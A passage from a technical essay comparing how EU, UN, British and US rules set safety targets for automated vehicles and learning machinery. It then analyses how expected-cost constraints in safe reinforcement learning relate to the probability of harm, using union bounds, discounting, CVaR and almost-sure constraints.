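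This should suit learned controllers in one respect, since an argument can draw on whatever evidence a neural network can provide. It also means much depends on the people who read the argument. In September 2026 British officials pointed out that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching provision on how to assess them, and that some assessment provisions match no requirement. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists their paper among the proposals for a second phase of the rules.

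Two other papers on that list concern learned controllers directly. Japan wants the group to consider "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perceiving the road to deciding what to do. Its paper notes that it is hard to see why such a model made a decision, to reproduce the decision, and to find the root cause after a crash. It proposes identifying the issues first and amending the rules later. The Netherlands suggests regulating AI through the company's processes, such as how it handles data, develops models and controls changes. Manufacturers would then not need AI tests for each product or a new approval for each model update. But approval would depend even more on procedures and less on what the updated model does. Auditing those procedures may not be enough, because retraining can alter a vehicle's behaviour in situations nobody meant to change.

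### One death in ten million hours

The EU already had its own law, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles that work in a predefined area, drive a fixed route between two hubs, or park themselves. It defines *unreasonable risk* as an overall risk to occupants and other road users that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. As written, this benchmark is weaker than the UN's because manual drivers include people who are tired or drunk. But when the manufacturer sets its acceptance criteria, it must also take into account any available data on competently and carefully driven vehicles.

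A footnote gives an "indicative aggregated acceptance criteria of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour", based on EU accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars, that could be considered when such systems enter the market. This is one death in ten million hours of operation. If 1,500 driverless taxis each drove 3,000 hours a year, they would drive 4.5 million hours a year in total, and the criterion would allow about one death every two years.

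The EU figure counts deaths from all hazards and causes combined, including a network that misjudges a scene. The ISO 26262 limit for ASIL D hardware, 10⁻⁸ per hour, is ten times stricter, but it covers only component breakdowns for one safety goal. The footnote doesn't specify whether a death counts when another driver was at fault, which could greatly change a manufacturer's result.

Mathematically, the criterion is an expected cost. Each death counts as 1 and everything else as 0, and the average per hour of driving must stay below 10⁻⁷. Like the crash rate in the false-braking example, the criterion measures a real harm, and its limit comes from accident records. The manufacturer may use other metrics and methods if it can show that they lead to an absence of unreasonable risk.

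The regulation also limits how far good performance in one scenario can offset bad performance in another. Its annex on assessment requires the manufacturer to show that the system will not increase risk compared with manual driving, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. Suppose that human drivers on a certain route injure ten people per million hours, eight while following other traffic and two at pedestrian crossings. Over the same number of hours, an automated system injures three people while following traffic and five at crossings. The system passes the overall comparison because its total is eight rather than ten, but it fails the comparison for crossings, where it injures two and a half times as many people as human drivers do.

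How strict this is depends on how finely the manufacturer divides the scenarios. A scenario such as "pedestrian at a crossing" still averages over adults, children and wheelchair users, in daylight and in rain. The regulation requires a documented method for generating scenarios and gives example lists of objects and events, but it sets no rule for when to stop dividing them. The approval authority reviews the manufacturer's argument through spot checks, so it may miss scenarios that are too broad.

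### A car cuts in

Some scenarios come with fixed limits. One of these concerns another vehicle that cuts in ahead. The regulation uses the *time to collision*, which is the gap between the vehicles divided by the difference in their speeds. The automated vehicle must avoid a crash whenever the time to collision at the moment of the cut-in is above

v / (2β) + ρ + τ/2

Here v is the speed difference, β is the strongest braking the vehicle can use, ρ is the time it takes to start emergency braking, and τ is the time the brakes need to reach full strength. A vehicle braking at β closes a distance of v²/(2β) before it matches the other's speed, and dividing by v gives the time v/(2β). The vehicle is not yet braking during ρ, so that time is added in full. While the brakes build up, they work at about half strength on average, which adds roughly τ/2.

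For an ordinary car the regulation assumes β = 6 m/s², ρ = 0.1 s and τ = 0.3 s. Take a speed difference of 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s:

13.9 / 12 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 1.41 seconds

At that closing speed, 1.41 seconds is a gap of just under 20 metres. If the other car moves more than 30 centimetres into the lane when it is 20 metres ahead, and was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand, the automated car must avoid a collision, whatever the weather. At 15 metres, the regulation allows for the possibility of a crash. The system may then switch from avoiding the collision to reducing its severity, but only if the manufacturer can demonstrate that this is safer for the people involved.

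A vehicle with standing passengers cannot brake as hard without throwing them over, so the regulation assumes β = 2.4 m/s² when another vehicle cuts in. This raises the threshold to 3.05 seconds, or about 42 metres.

Reacting within a tenth of a second requires better than human performance. Elsewhere in the same annex, where an automated vehicle turns across other traffic, the regulation allows the approaching traffic 1.5 seconds to react. Using that value in the cut-in formula, the threshold for a car would be 2.81 seconds, or 39 metres. At cut-in distances between 20 and 39 metres, the automated car must therefore avoid crashes that a driver with a 1.5-second reaction time would have.

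The limits for pedestrians and cyclists are similar. A vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h in town or on country roads must avoid any pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h, and any cyclist who does so at up to 15 km/h. If something hides the person until late, the vehicle must slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. A manufacturer may deviate from these parameters if it documents its own metrics and assumptions and supports them with data from vehicles in service.

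These are pass/fail rules, so good performance elsewhere cannot offset a failure. But passing the tests gives little evidence about how likely a failure is. A controller that mishandles one cut-in in a hundred has a 95% chance of completing five test runs without a crash (0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95). The regulation requires tests of the most relevant scenarios and leaves statistical confidence to the manufacturer's validation plan.

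The type-approval authority, or a technical service acting for it, reads the documentation, inspects the hazard analysis, watches the vehicle on a track and in real traffic, and simulates faults in individual units to see how the system reacts. Simulation can support the case but cannot replace the physical tests. The manufacturer's safety management system needs a separate certificate, valid for up to three years. The manufacturer remains responsible for safety after approval.

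The manufacturer has to list every input variable in the documentation and describe how each one affects the system's behaviour, which will be difficult for learned controllers. An engineer can explain in a line how a wheel-speed sensor affects a braking formula, but nobody can give the same kind of description for a camera image that passes through a network with millions of weights. The manufacturer and the authority will have to agree on what counts as a description.

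### The parking amendment

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), dated 3 March 2026, covers automated valet parking, in which a car finds a parking space on its own. It did not change the definition of unreasonable risk, the fatality criterion or the cut-in table. Before this regulation, EU law let manufacturers register no more than 1,500 fully automated vehicles of one type per year. The European Commission wants to lift this cap, starting with parking systems, which it judged ready. A companion act, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026), covers valet parking in vehicles built in unlimited numbers.

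The parking rules allow a larger market but are stricter. The car may not exceed 30 km/h, and the thresholds for cut-ins and crossings do not apply. It must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in its path. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria, and the basic tests include placing an object behind a curve, at the top of a downward ramp and in the middle of the parking space.

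The test object, though, is defined as the smallest pedestrian or other vulnerable road user that the parking system can detect and react to, and the manufacturer specifies it. Read literally, this definition would allow a system that cannot detect a crawling toddler to be tested with something larger. The duty to avoid all collisions still covers the toddler, and under the 2022 text assessors are to pay special attention to children and prams in car parks. An alert authority would therefore ask for the smaller object, although the definition alone does not require it to.

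### Why Britain chose behaviours

Under its Automated Vehicles Act 2024, Britain will authorise a self-driving vehicle only if it can travel safely and legally on its own. The transport minister must publish a statement of safety principles to guide that decision. The Act requires the principles to aim for self-driving vehicles that are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for roads that are safer than they would otherwise be.

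Before publishing a draft on 17 June 2026, the Department for Transport considered and rejected a numerical standard, such as requiring vehicles to have a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. A small number of vehicles in a few places will not produce enough data for a statistically significant result in the short to medium term. Choosing a benchmark is also hard, because risk varies between types of road and some police forces have had trouble recording collisions reliably. Most importantly, the minister has to decide before the vehicles are on the road, when there are no collision figures for them yet.

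The EU's figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour is very hard to check with fleet data. A hundred vehicles driving 3,000 hours a year each would cover 300,000 hours and be expected to cause 0.03 deaths. A fleet with ten times that death rate would be expected to cause 0.3, so in most years neither fleet would have a death and nobody could tell them apart.

The draft therefore describes conduct. Under its ten principles, a vehicle should, among other things, obey traffic law, anticipate hazards, adapt to weather, behave predictably, interact safely with emergency services and stay within the conditions it was designed for. It should also avoid any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. The department also points to work by the agencies that run driving tests and approve vehicles, which have adapted the framework that driving examiners use. The Dutch approval authority is considering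 a similar idea for automated lane keeping. It defines a competent and careful driver as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

The department considers that vehicles that show the behaviours of careful and competent drivers will collectively be as safe as those drivers. This reasoning has a gap for learned controllers. A driving examiner can assume that a person who stops for a pedestrian in a blue coat will also stop for one in a patterned coat. The examiner cannot assume this of a neural network, which may fail in situations that no examiner of human drivers would think to test. Behavioural tests are still useful, but their scenarios must come from an analysis of how the network could fail as well as from the human driving test.

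Critics had raised other objections in 2025, when the department first asked for evidence. Its summary of the 80 responses, also called *Automated vehicles* (2026), reports that some disliked relying on manufacturers' own safety cases and compared this unfavourably with how governments license drivers and regulate medicines. Some doubted that structured tests could reflect real traffic. Others thought a human benchmark unambitious, given what the public expects of trains and aircraft, or found "absence of unreasonable risk" too vague to apply. A few proposed that authorities should first judge whether the developer had followed good engineering practice, and compare the vehicle with human drivers later, once there was data from its use on the road. The department ended up with something close to this, since the Act also requires the minister to report every year on how the fleet performs.

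The consultation on the draft ran until 9 September 2026, and the final statement is due to go before Parliament in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), the insurance brokers' association.

Britain has also argued for its interpretation at the UN. In May 2026 it proposed that the guidance on Regulation No. 185 should accept behaviour-based approaches as well as comparisons with a *reference driver*, a model of how a human would have responded (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026). Under a further proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers may combine approaches and should explain their choice, and no single approach is presumed better. The World Forum could adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to the timetable in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). The regulation should take effect about two months earlier, so the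 first applicants may have to settle what "competent and careful" means with their own national authority.

### The United States checks afterwards

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so no official has to accept a safety case before a driverless car goes on sale. The United States still supported the UN rules, and NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a request for comments from the federal road safety regulator, explains the resulting commitment. Each member of the 1998 treaty is expected to start a process for adopting all or part of the regulation. If it decides it cannot, it sends the World Forum a written notice with its reasons.

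Several commenters wanted more than the draft offered. Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation that tests cars, accepted the comparison with a human driver in principle but called it "by itself insufficient without objective evaluation criteria". Manufacturers that certify their own vehicles need such criteria to know what they are certifying, and the regulator needs them to assess a vehicle that goes wrong. Consumer Reports also warned that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" unless the regulator or an independent expert assessed them. This objection is stronger in the United States than in Europe, where an authority must at least read the safety case. AAMVA (2026), which represents the state officials who register vehicles and license drivers, was more satisfied with the draft and supported its preference for performance requirements over prescriptive ones.

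Consumer Reports also asked for the miles driven with the system engaged, because a crash count means little without that figure. A federal order already requires manufacturers to report certain crashes. The IIHS (2026), a research institute funded by insurers, described the order as the only national requirement of its kind.

On 8 July 2026 the regulator wrote to developers of driverless vehicles about "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and failed to respond to flares and traffic cones. The regulator called this a "functional insufficiency", the term ISO 21448 uses for dangerous behaviour without a fault. A developer whose fleet had an excellent crash rate could still receive such a letter, because the regulator objected to one kind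 of behaviour rather than to an average.

Later that month the regulator opened a consultation on new voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on safety cases, management systems and emergency responders. According to GlobalAutoRegs, comments close on 31 July 2027, so even this voluntary American guidance is some way off.

### Machines whose safety functions learn

Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 on machinery covers the warehouse vehicle. It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. Both require the maker to assess the risk of each hazard and meet a list of essential safety requirements. The new regulation adds provisions for software with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour".

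The maker's risk assessment must include hazards that could arise as such behaviour evolves in the way the maker intended. The control system must not let the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. It must also record data on safety-related decisions, and the law requires this data to be kept for a year. It must be possible to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe. An autonomous mobile machine must either stay in a protected zone or carry devices that detect people and obstacles nearby.

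The larger change is that a notified body must be involved if a safety function depends on self-evolving behaviour that uses machine learning, even if the maker has followed all the relevant European standards. Makers of most machines can still assess their own products. The notified body can examine the design and a sample machine, approve and monitor the maker's quality system, or inspect each machine. When the learned safety function is built into a larger machine, this requirement covers only the system that performs that function.

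The choice at the end of the discussion of TR 5469 therefore affects whether the developer needs a notified body. If the learned controller itself is responsible for slowing to 1 m/s near people, the developer probably needs one. If a conventional laser scanner overrides the network, the learned part performs no safety function and this particular duty does not apply. The first case is uncertain because the phrase "self-evolving" fits some learned controllers badly. A network that the developer freezes before sale acquired its behaviour by machine learning but does not evolve in use. A cautious developer would ask a notified body early.

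The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses the same distinction. In its original text, an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by listed laws, including machinery law, and that product needs third-party assessment. Its developer has further duties on data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and robustness, which the notified body checks in the same procedure. Road vehicles are on a different list, and most of these duties do not apply to them directly. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties for AI in products, to August 2028 at the latest, as part of a wider revision of the Act. A developer preparing for January 2027 can plan around the machinery regulation with some confidence, but the 2024 wording of the AI Act is not a reliable basis for planning.

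### Which rules set a number, and who checks it

| Rules | Number for overall risk | Limits for single scenarios or functions | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | None; the manufacturer explains how it meets the human standard | Mainly the manufacturer's own scenarios and criteria | Type-approval authority, before sale and through reports afterwards |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, indicative | Fixed collision-avoidance limits; no added risk in any safety-relevant scenario | Type-approval authority or its technical service |
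| Britain's draft principles | None | Ten behaviours, without figures | Transport minister, at authorisation and in yearly reports |
| US federal rules | None for automated driving | None for automated driving | Manufacturer first, regulator after sale |
| EU Regulation 2023/1230 | None | Requirements for each hazard; standards supply failure bands for each safety function | Notified body, if the safety function is self-evolving |

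The EU vehicle regulation is the only one of the five with a figure for total risk, and a manufacturer may replace that figure. The regulation's figures for single scenarios define situations in which the vehicle must not crash, and don't set an allowed crash rate. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to add UN Regulation No. 185, which has no figure for total risk, to its own type-approval law soon. It will then be an open question how much the total-risk figure in the EU footnote still matters.

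A developer who reported "average cost 20, limit 25" to any of these bodies would probably find it easiest to discuss the result in terms of the EU figure, because that is also an average. The authority would want to know how many deaths per hour correspond to 20 unsafe steps per trip, and would then ask for a separate result for pedestrian crossings.

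## What a bound on average cost says about the chance of a hazard

An authority would need to know how the unsafe steps are distributed across trips, and which of them could hurt someone, to turn an average of 20 or 25 unsafe steps per trip into a chance of harm. The average doesn't include this information, but under certain conditions it puts an upper limit on the chance of a hazard.

### One average, two very different vehicles

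Suppose two versions of the warehouse vehicle both average 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step trip. The *steady* vehicle goes too fast near people for 25 steps on every trip. The *erratic* vehicle has no unsafe steps on 39 of every 40 trips, but goes too fast near people for all 1,000 steps of the remaining trip. The chance that a trip contains at least one unsafe step is 100% for the steady vehicle and 2.5% for the erratic one.

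No vehicle with this average can fall outside that range. Let N be the number of unsafe steps in a trip. Then

average of N = (chance that N is at least 1) × (average of N on the trips that have any)

The last factor lies between 1 and 1,000, so if the average of N is 25, the chance of an unsafe trip can be anything from 2.5% to 100%. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an expected-cost constraint can be met even if every episode has violations, as long as their total stays within the budget. In their view, such a constraint is often unsuitable for safety-critical uses such as driving, where even one collision with a pedestrian is unacceptable.

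### A pedestrian strike among the kerb contacts

An average loses more information when the designer adds different dangers together. Suppose a delivery vehicle incurs a cost of 1 for touching a kerb and 100 for hitting a pedestrian. With its old controller, the vehicle touches two kerbs per trip on average and never hits anyone, so its average cost is 2. After retraining, it touches one kerb per trip but hits a pedestrian once in 200 trips. Its average cost falls to 1 + 100/200 = 1.5, so it counts as safer by this measure even though it now hits pedestrians.

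A heavier penalty lowers the rate of pedestrian strikes that fewer kerb contacts can offset, but no finite penalty reduces that rate to zero. At 1,000 points per strike, the retrained vehicle's cost would be 6, which would reveal the hazard. But a vehicle that hit someone once in 2,000 trips would again score 1.5.

A limit on the probability of "any contact" would pool the dangers in the same way. The remedy is to set a separate limit for each danger, as Berducci and Grosu did for their cart and pole. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) also allows several safe regions, each with its own limit on the probability of leaving it.

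### From an expected count to a probability

Take one danger, and let the cost be 1 at every unsafe step and 0 at every other step, without discounting. Write Uₜ for the cost at step t of a trip with n steps. Then

P(at least one unsafe step) ≤ P(U₁ = 1) + … + P(Uₙ = 1)

= E[U₁] + … + E[Uₙ]

= E[U₁ + … + Uₙ]

The first line is the *union bound*. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. If steps 400 and 401 are both unsafe, the trip counts once on the left and twice on the right. The second line holds because the average of a quantity that is either 0 or 1 equals the probability that it is 1. The third holds because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, even when one unsafe step makes the next more likely. So the chance of at least one unsafe step is at most the expected number of unsafe steps.

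*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) sets out this chain and traces it to earlier work on planning for space robots. With a budget of 25 unsafe steps per trip, the chain bounds the chance of an unsafe trip at 25 for both the steady and the erratic vehicle, which tells us nothing because a probability cannot exceed 1. The budget must be below 1 to guarantee anything about that chance. To guarantee that it is at most 5%, the budget must be 0.05 unsafe steps per trip, which is 500 times stricter than 25.

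Paternain and colleagues proved the result in a form that a training algorithm can use. For an episode of 1,000 steps, they require the average share of safe steps to be at least 1 − δ/1,000, where δ is the permitted chance of an unsafe episode. Any policy that meets this requirement stays safe for the whole episode with probability at least 1 − δ. They constrained the average because they had no straightforward way to train on the probability that a whole episode is safe. Chen and colleagues later gave a formula for improving that probability directly.

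The stricter budget may be impossible to meet. Paternain and colleagues guarantee a solution only if some policy has a failure chance of at most δ/1,000, which is one unsafe episode in 20,000 when δ = 5%. The factor of 1,000 allows for policies like the erratic vehicle's, which takes 1,000 unsafe steps every time it fails.

### What the stricter budget costs in performance

The conversion also works in the other direction, with a weaker result. No trip can have more than 1,000 unsafe steps, so a policy with a failure chance of at most δ has an expected number of at most 1,000δ. Together:

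E[N] ≤ δ ⟹ P(N ≥ 1) ≤ δ ⟹ E[N] ≤ 1,000δ

With δ = 2.5%, the last expression equals 25, so every policy with at most a 2.5% chance of an unsafe trip meets the budget of 25. The steady vehicle also meets this budget, even though it is unsafe on every trip.

Chen and colleagues use this pair of implications to work out how much reward a developer gives up by using the strict budget instead of limiting the probability itself. Let R be the best reward under the chance constraint and R′ the best reward under the strict budget. For episodes of 1,000 steps, their theorem gives

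R′ ≤ R ≤ R′ + 0.999 · λδ

Here λ is the rate at which the best reward would rise if the developer relaxed the required share of safe steps. If λ is 200 and δ is 5%, the strict budget lowers the reward by at most 10 points. The theorem assumes that the network can represent any policy. If it can only approximate every policy, the bound gains a small error term.

The possible loss shrinks as δ shrinks, unless λ grows faster. Chen and colleagues warn that λ depends on δ, and a very demanding safety level could make λ large. Their result still suggests that a developer aiming for a tiny failure probability may lose little by limiting average cost, provided the budget is also tiny.

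### When later steps count for less

Many algorithms discount later costs, which breaks the simple conversion. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the last step of a 1,000-step trip has a weight of only 0.00004. A vehicle that was unsafe only at the last step of every trip would have a discounted cost of 0.00004, even though its chance of an unsafe trip would be 100%.

Paternain and colleagues choose a time horizon and set the cost budget low enough to bound the chance of failure within it. For a failure chance of at most δ over 1,000 steps, the discounted cost must be at most 0.00004δ. The guarantee does not extend beyond the chosen horizon.

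Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, calculate what happens if the developer leaves the budget as it was. In their version, each of the n steps has an allowance of δ/n, and the algorithm discounts both the costs and the allowances. The chance of an unsafe episode is then at most κδ, where

κ = (1 + γ⁻¹ + γ⁻² + … + γ⁻⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾) / n

For 1,000 steps and an intended δ of 5%, the formula gives these results:

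| Discount factor γ | Correction κ | Guaranteed limit on unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | 1 | 5% |
| 0.9999 | 1.05 | 5.3% |
| 0.999 | 1.72 | 8.6% |
| 0.99 | about 2,300 | none |

Dividing the budget by κ restores the original guarantee. This tightens the budget modestly at γ = 0.999, but by a factor of 2,300 at γ = 0.99. A certifier therefore learns little from a discounted cost unless the developer also reports the discount factor and the episode length.

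Mestres and colleagues still used discounting in their own experiments with a walking robot and a small drone because it worked better in practice. They also report that limiting the probability directly tended to stall learning, possibly because the signal was so sparse. Each episode counts only as safe or unsafe, so the algorithm gets little information about which step to change. They therefore trained with a constraint on cumulative cost, designed so that any policy meeting it would also meet the probability limit. They note that a policy can meet the probability limit and still fail the cost constraint.

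### From an hourly rate to a ten-second episode

How small would the budget have to be to satisfy a certifier? Take a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the EU's indicative figure for deaths. The arithmetic that follows is illustrative and comes from neither a standard nor a research paper. The drone episodes of Mestres and colleagues lasted 10 seconds at 100 steps a second, which is 1,000 steps, and an hour contains 360 such episodes. The limit per episode is then

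10⁻⁷ / 360 ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

This is one death in 3.6 billion episodes. A developer who assigned a cost of 1 to each death would need an expected-cost budget of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ per episode, and a budget of 25 is 90 billion times larger. The warehouse vehicle's trips last 100 seconds, so its limit would be 2.8 × 10⁻⁹ per trip, and a budget of 25 is nine billion times larger.

This comparison is unfair to the research budget in one respect, because an unsafe step is not a death. Suppose that each unsafe step leads to a death with probability q. With 25 unsafe steps per ten-second episode, the expected number of deaths is 25q, and to meet the limit q has to be at most

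2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ / 25 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹

or one in 90 billion. For some costs this might be plausible. If the designer had drawn the "unsafe" zone so generously that entering it was almost always harmless, a budget of 25 could be compatible with a very safe machine. But the developer would have to show this, and it would be hard to show for a vehicle that drives too fast within 2 metres of people.

### The case for averages

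An average can still be the right kind of measure despite the size of the gap. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) considers irreversible failures, such as a two-legged robot falling over. In its model, the robot incurs a cost of 1 when it enters the unsafe region, then stays there at no further cost. The total cost of an episode is therefore either 0 or 1, and its average equals the probability of failure. Limiting the expected cost to δ is then equivalent to the chance constraint that the probability of failure is at most δ, so the union bound is not needed.

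Many serious hazards fit this description. Kushwaha and colleagues list a spacecraft crash during landing or docking, a patient's death and a power grid blackout. A collision with a pedestrian could also end the episode.

Wagener and colleagues show that the discounted cost is a weighted average of the failure probabilities over horizons of different lengths, as if each episode stopped at a random moment. With γ = 0.99, this moment comes after about 100 steps on average, which at 100 steps per second would be one second into a ten-second drone flight.

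Certifiers also use averages. The failure figure in the machinery standards, like the EU's figure for deaths, is an expected cost per hour of operation. A fleet of 1,000 machines has an average failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour if one machine fails at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour and the other 999 never fail. The fleet average hides the bad machine, just as the average of 25 hides the erratic vehicle's fortieth trip.

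Averages also have a practical advantage, because expected numbers of events add up exactly even when the events depend on one another. The probability that at least one event happens, by contrast, depends on how often the events coincide. Additivity lets a developer divide a tolerable crash rate among several hazardous behaviours, and it lets a training algorithm add up costs step by step. The hourly failure rates are averages too, so rejecting expected cost merely because it is an average would mean rejecting them as well.

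### What still separates the two averages

A certifier's rate counts dangerous failures or injuries, whereas a typical research cost counts time steps. If the warehouse vehicle speeds past someone for half a second, it incurs a cost of 5 at ten steps a second. If a faster computer made 100 decisions a second, the same behaviour would incur a cost of 50, though nobody would be in more danger. Counting entries into the danger zone instead of time steps would remove this effect, but the developer would still have to estimate how likely an entry is to lead to an injury.

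Cost functions in research also tend to combine dangers that a certifier wants to see separately. If a single limit kept all contacts, and therefore pedestrian strikes, below 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ per episode, the delivery vehicle would have to avoid kerbs as reliably as people, and it would probably learn to stay parked. Separate costs let the developer allow an occasional kerb contact while setting a far stricter limit for strikes. The sum of the separate limits also bounds the chance that at least one of the dangers occurs.

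Even where researchers limit a probability, the targets differ enormously. Chen and colleagues aimed for 95% safe episodes in their simulated tasks. The 5% of unsafe episodes this allows is about 180 million times 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, although breaking a speed limit in a simulated moon landing is much less serious than killing someone.

Finally, an average from a limited number of episodes is only an estimate, and a certifier will ask how far to trust it. *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints* (Belzner and Wirsing, 2021) accounts for this uncertainty by requiring both a minimum probability that an episode is safe and a minimum confidence that the policy meets that probability. The method starts by treating every possible safety probability as equally likely, then updates this belief after each episode.

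By that calculation, 58 episodes without a failure give 95% confidence that at least 95% of episodes are safe. If one episode fails, the same confidence requires 92 episodes in total. It takes about 11 billion episodes without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure probability is at most 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Belzner and Wirsing's checking procedure runs until there is 95% confidence that the policy either meets or misses the requirement. This saves episodes, but it gives a policy just below the required level repeated chances to pass. The 95% depends on the starting belief about the policy, so some bad policies could have more than a 5% chance of passing. A certifier would want to agree on the starting belief and the stopping rule before testing begins.

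### High probability of what?

Papers on safe reinforcement learning often claim safety "with high probability". This can mean that a given trip is probably safe, or that the training process probably satisfies its constraint, which may limit only the average cost.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers a guarantee about training, so that a robot can learn in the real world without exceeding its cost limit. The algorithm starts from a rough model of how the robot moves, with a known bound on its error. It draws many possible versions of the robot's true behaviour and looks for a policy whose expected cost stays within a tightened limit in all of them. If it draws enough versions, at least one is probably close to the truth, so the policy should also stay within the original limit on the real robot. As the robot collects data, the uncertainty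 shrinks and the algorithm can permit bolder policies.

The proof also requires a starting policy that is safe, with some margin, under every version that the initial model allows. The theory can require a large number of versions, but Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer were enough in practice.

Under these assumptions, every policy the robot uses during training has an expected cost within the budget, with high probability. Suppose this probability is 99% and the budget is 25. If a developer repeated the training many times, the expected cost would stay within the budget throughout at least 99% of the runs. But in each of those runs, the robot could still behave like the steady vehicle and take 25 unsafe steps in every episode.

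Mestres and colleagues also prove that, with high probability, no policy during training exceeds the limit by more than a certain margin. Their framework can use a chance constraint as the limit, which puts one probability inside another. For example, there might be a 99% chance that training produces a policy with at most a 5% chance of an unsafe episode. Only the 5% describes how often the finished machine fails, so only that figure can be compared with an hourly rate. The 99% is a level of confidence in the training process, much like Belzner and Wirsing's confidence figure.

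The guarantee also requires many episodes per update. Suppose an episode's cost is between 0 and 1 and the developer accepts a 0.1% chance of a bad estimate at each update. One of the theorem's conditions then requires about 166,000 episodes to keep the sampling error below 0.01, and about 2 × 10²⁰ to keep it below 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰. A statistical method designed for rare events would need far fewer, but still billions. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments used fewer episodes than the theorem requires, and that the trained robots were safer than the loose guarantees suggest.

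Guarantees about training matter most to people who are near the machine while it learns. Wachi and colleagues note whether each algorithm in their survey guarantees safety during training, in the finished policy or both. They list neither guarantee for Constrained Policy Optimization (Achiam and colleagues, 2017). If a developer trains in simulation and freezes the network before sale, the certifier needs evidence about the finished policy.

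### Limits on the worst trips and on every step

Researchers have also proposed constraints that are stricter than an average in some respect. Depending on the constraint, both the steady and the erratic vehicle pass, only one passes, or neither does.

| Constraint | Steady vehicle | Erratic vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| At most 25 unsafe steps per trip on average | Passes (25) | Passes (25) |
| At most a 5% chance of any unsafe step in a trip | Fails (100%) | Passes (2.5%) |
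| At most 25 unsafe steps on average in the worst 5% of trips | Passes (25) | Fails (500) |
| Never more than 25 unsafe steps in a trip | Passes | Fails |
| Never any unsafe step | Fails | Fails |

The constraint on the worst 5% of trips limits the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), a measure from finance. CVaR is the average cost of the worst trips, and the developer chooses what share of trips to include. For the erratic vehicle, half of the worst 5% of trips have 1,000 unsafe steps and the other half have none, so the CVaR is 500. According to Kushwaha and colleagues, such constraints often do not fit the linear structure of ordinary constrained processes and need specialised algorithms.

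CVaR measures how bad the bad trips are, which neither the average nor the chance constraint does. It is less useful for very rare hazards. Suppose the cost is 1 for a fatal collision and 0 otherwise, and one trip in a billion ends in one. The worst 5% of trips then consist almost entirely of trips without a collision, and their average cost, the CVaR, is the collision probability divided by 0.05. This is a fixed multiple of the average cost over all trips, so CVaR contains the same information as the average for yes-or-no costs this rare.

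*Almost-sure* constraints must hold with probability 1. The cumulative version requires the total cost of every trip to stay within the budget. Wachi and colleagues show that this is equivalent to a rule for each step. A counter starts each trip at 25 and falls by 1 at every unsafe step. When it reaches zero, the vehicle may not take another unsafe step on that trip. With discounting, the calculation also rescales the counter at each step.

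This excludes the erratic vehicle's disastrous fortieth trip, but it still allows 25 unsafe steps on every trip. For a serious hazard, a certifier would want the counter to start at zero. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) considers such constraints even during training, for applications such as planetary exploration and healthcare.

An almost-sure guarantee holds only within a mathematical model, and only if that model limits what can go wrong. Vignola and colleagues assume random disturbances that follow a bell curve, so a push of any size is possible, however unlikely. Under that assumption, no policy can guarantee that a moving vehicle will stay out of a danger zone. A developer who claims certainty has to assume a largest possible disturbance, and the certifier then has to judge whether disturbances in the real warehouse stay within that limit.

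*Per-state* constraints set a limit for each situation or moment instead of for the whole trip. Wachi and colleagues, however, use "state constraint" to mean a limit on the expected number of visits to unsafe states, which is an ordinary expected-cost constraint with a cost of 0 or 1. A stricter version limits the probability of being unsafe at each step, but even this can add up to a large risk over a trip. If each of 1,000 steps independently has a 1% chance of being unsafe, the chance of a completely safe trip is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. To guarantee a risk of at most 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ per episode through the union bound, the limit for each step would have to be 2.8 × 10⁻¹³.

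The strictest version requires the limit to hold at every step with certainty, though the limit may vary with the situation, as speed limits do along a road. This version is the closest to how safety engineers write requirements. "Slow to 1 m/s before coming within 2 m of anyone" is a rule about particular states, so a certifier can compare it directly with the first row of the warehouse vehicle's hazard list. But the rule applies to the vehicle's true distance from a person, and the controller has only the distance its sensors report. If the network misclassifies a crouching worker as cargo, the vehicle can hit the worker without its software detecting a violation at any step.

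## What benchmark experiments measure

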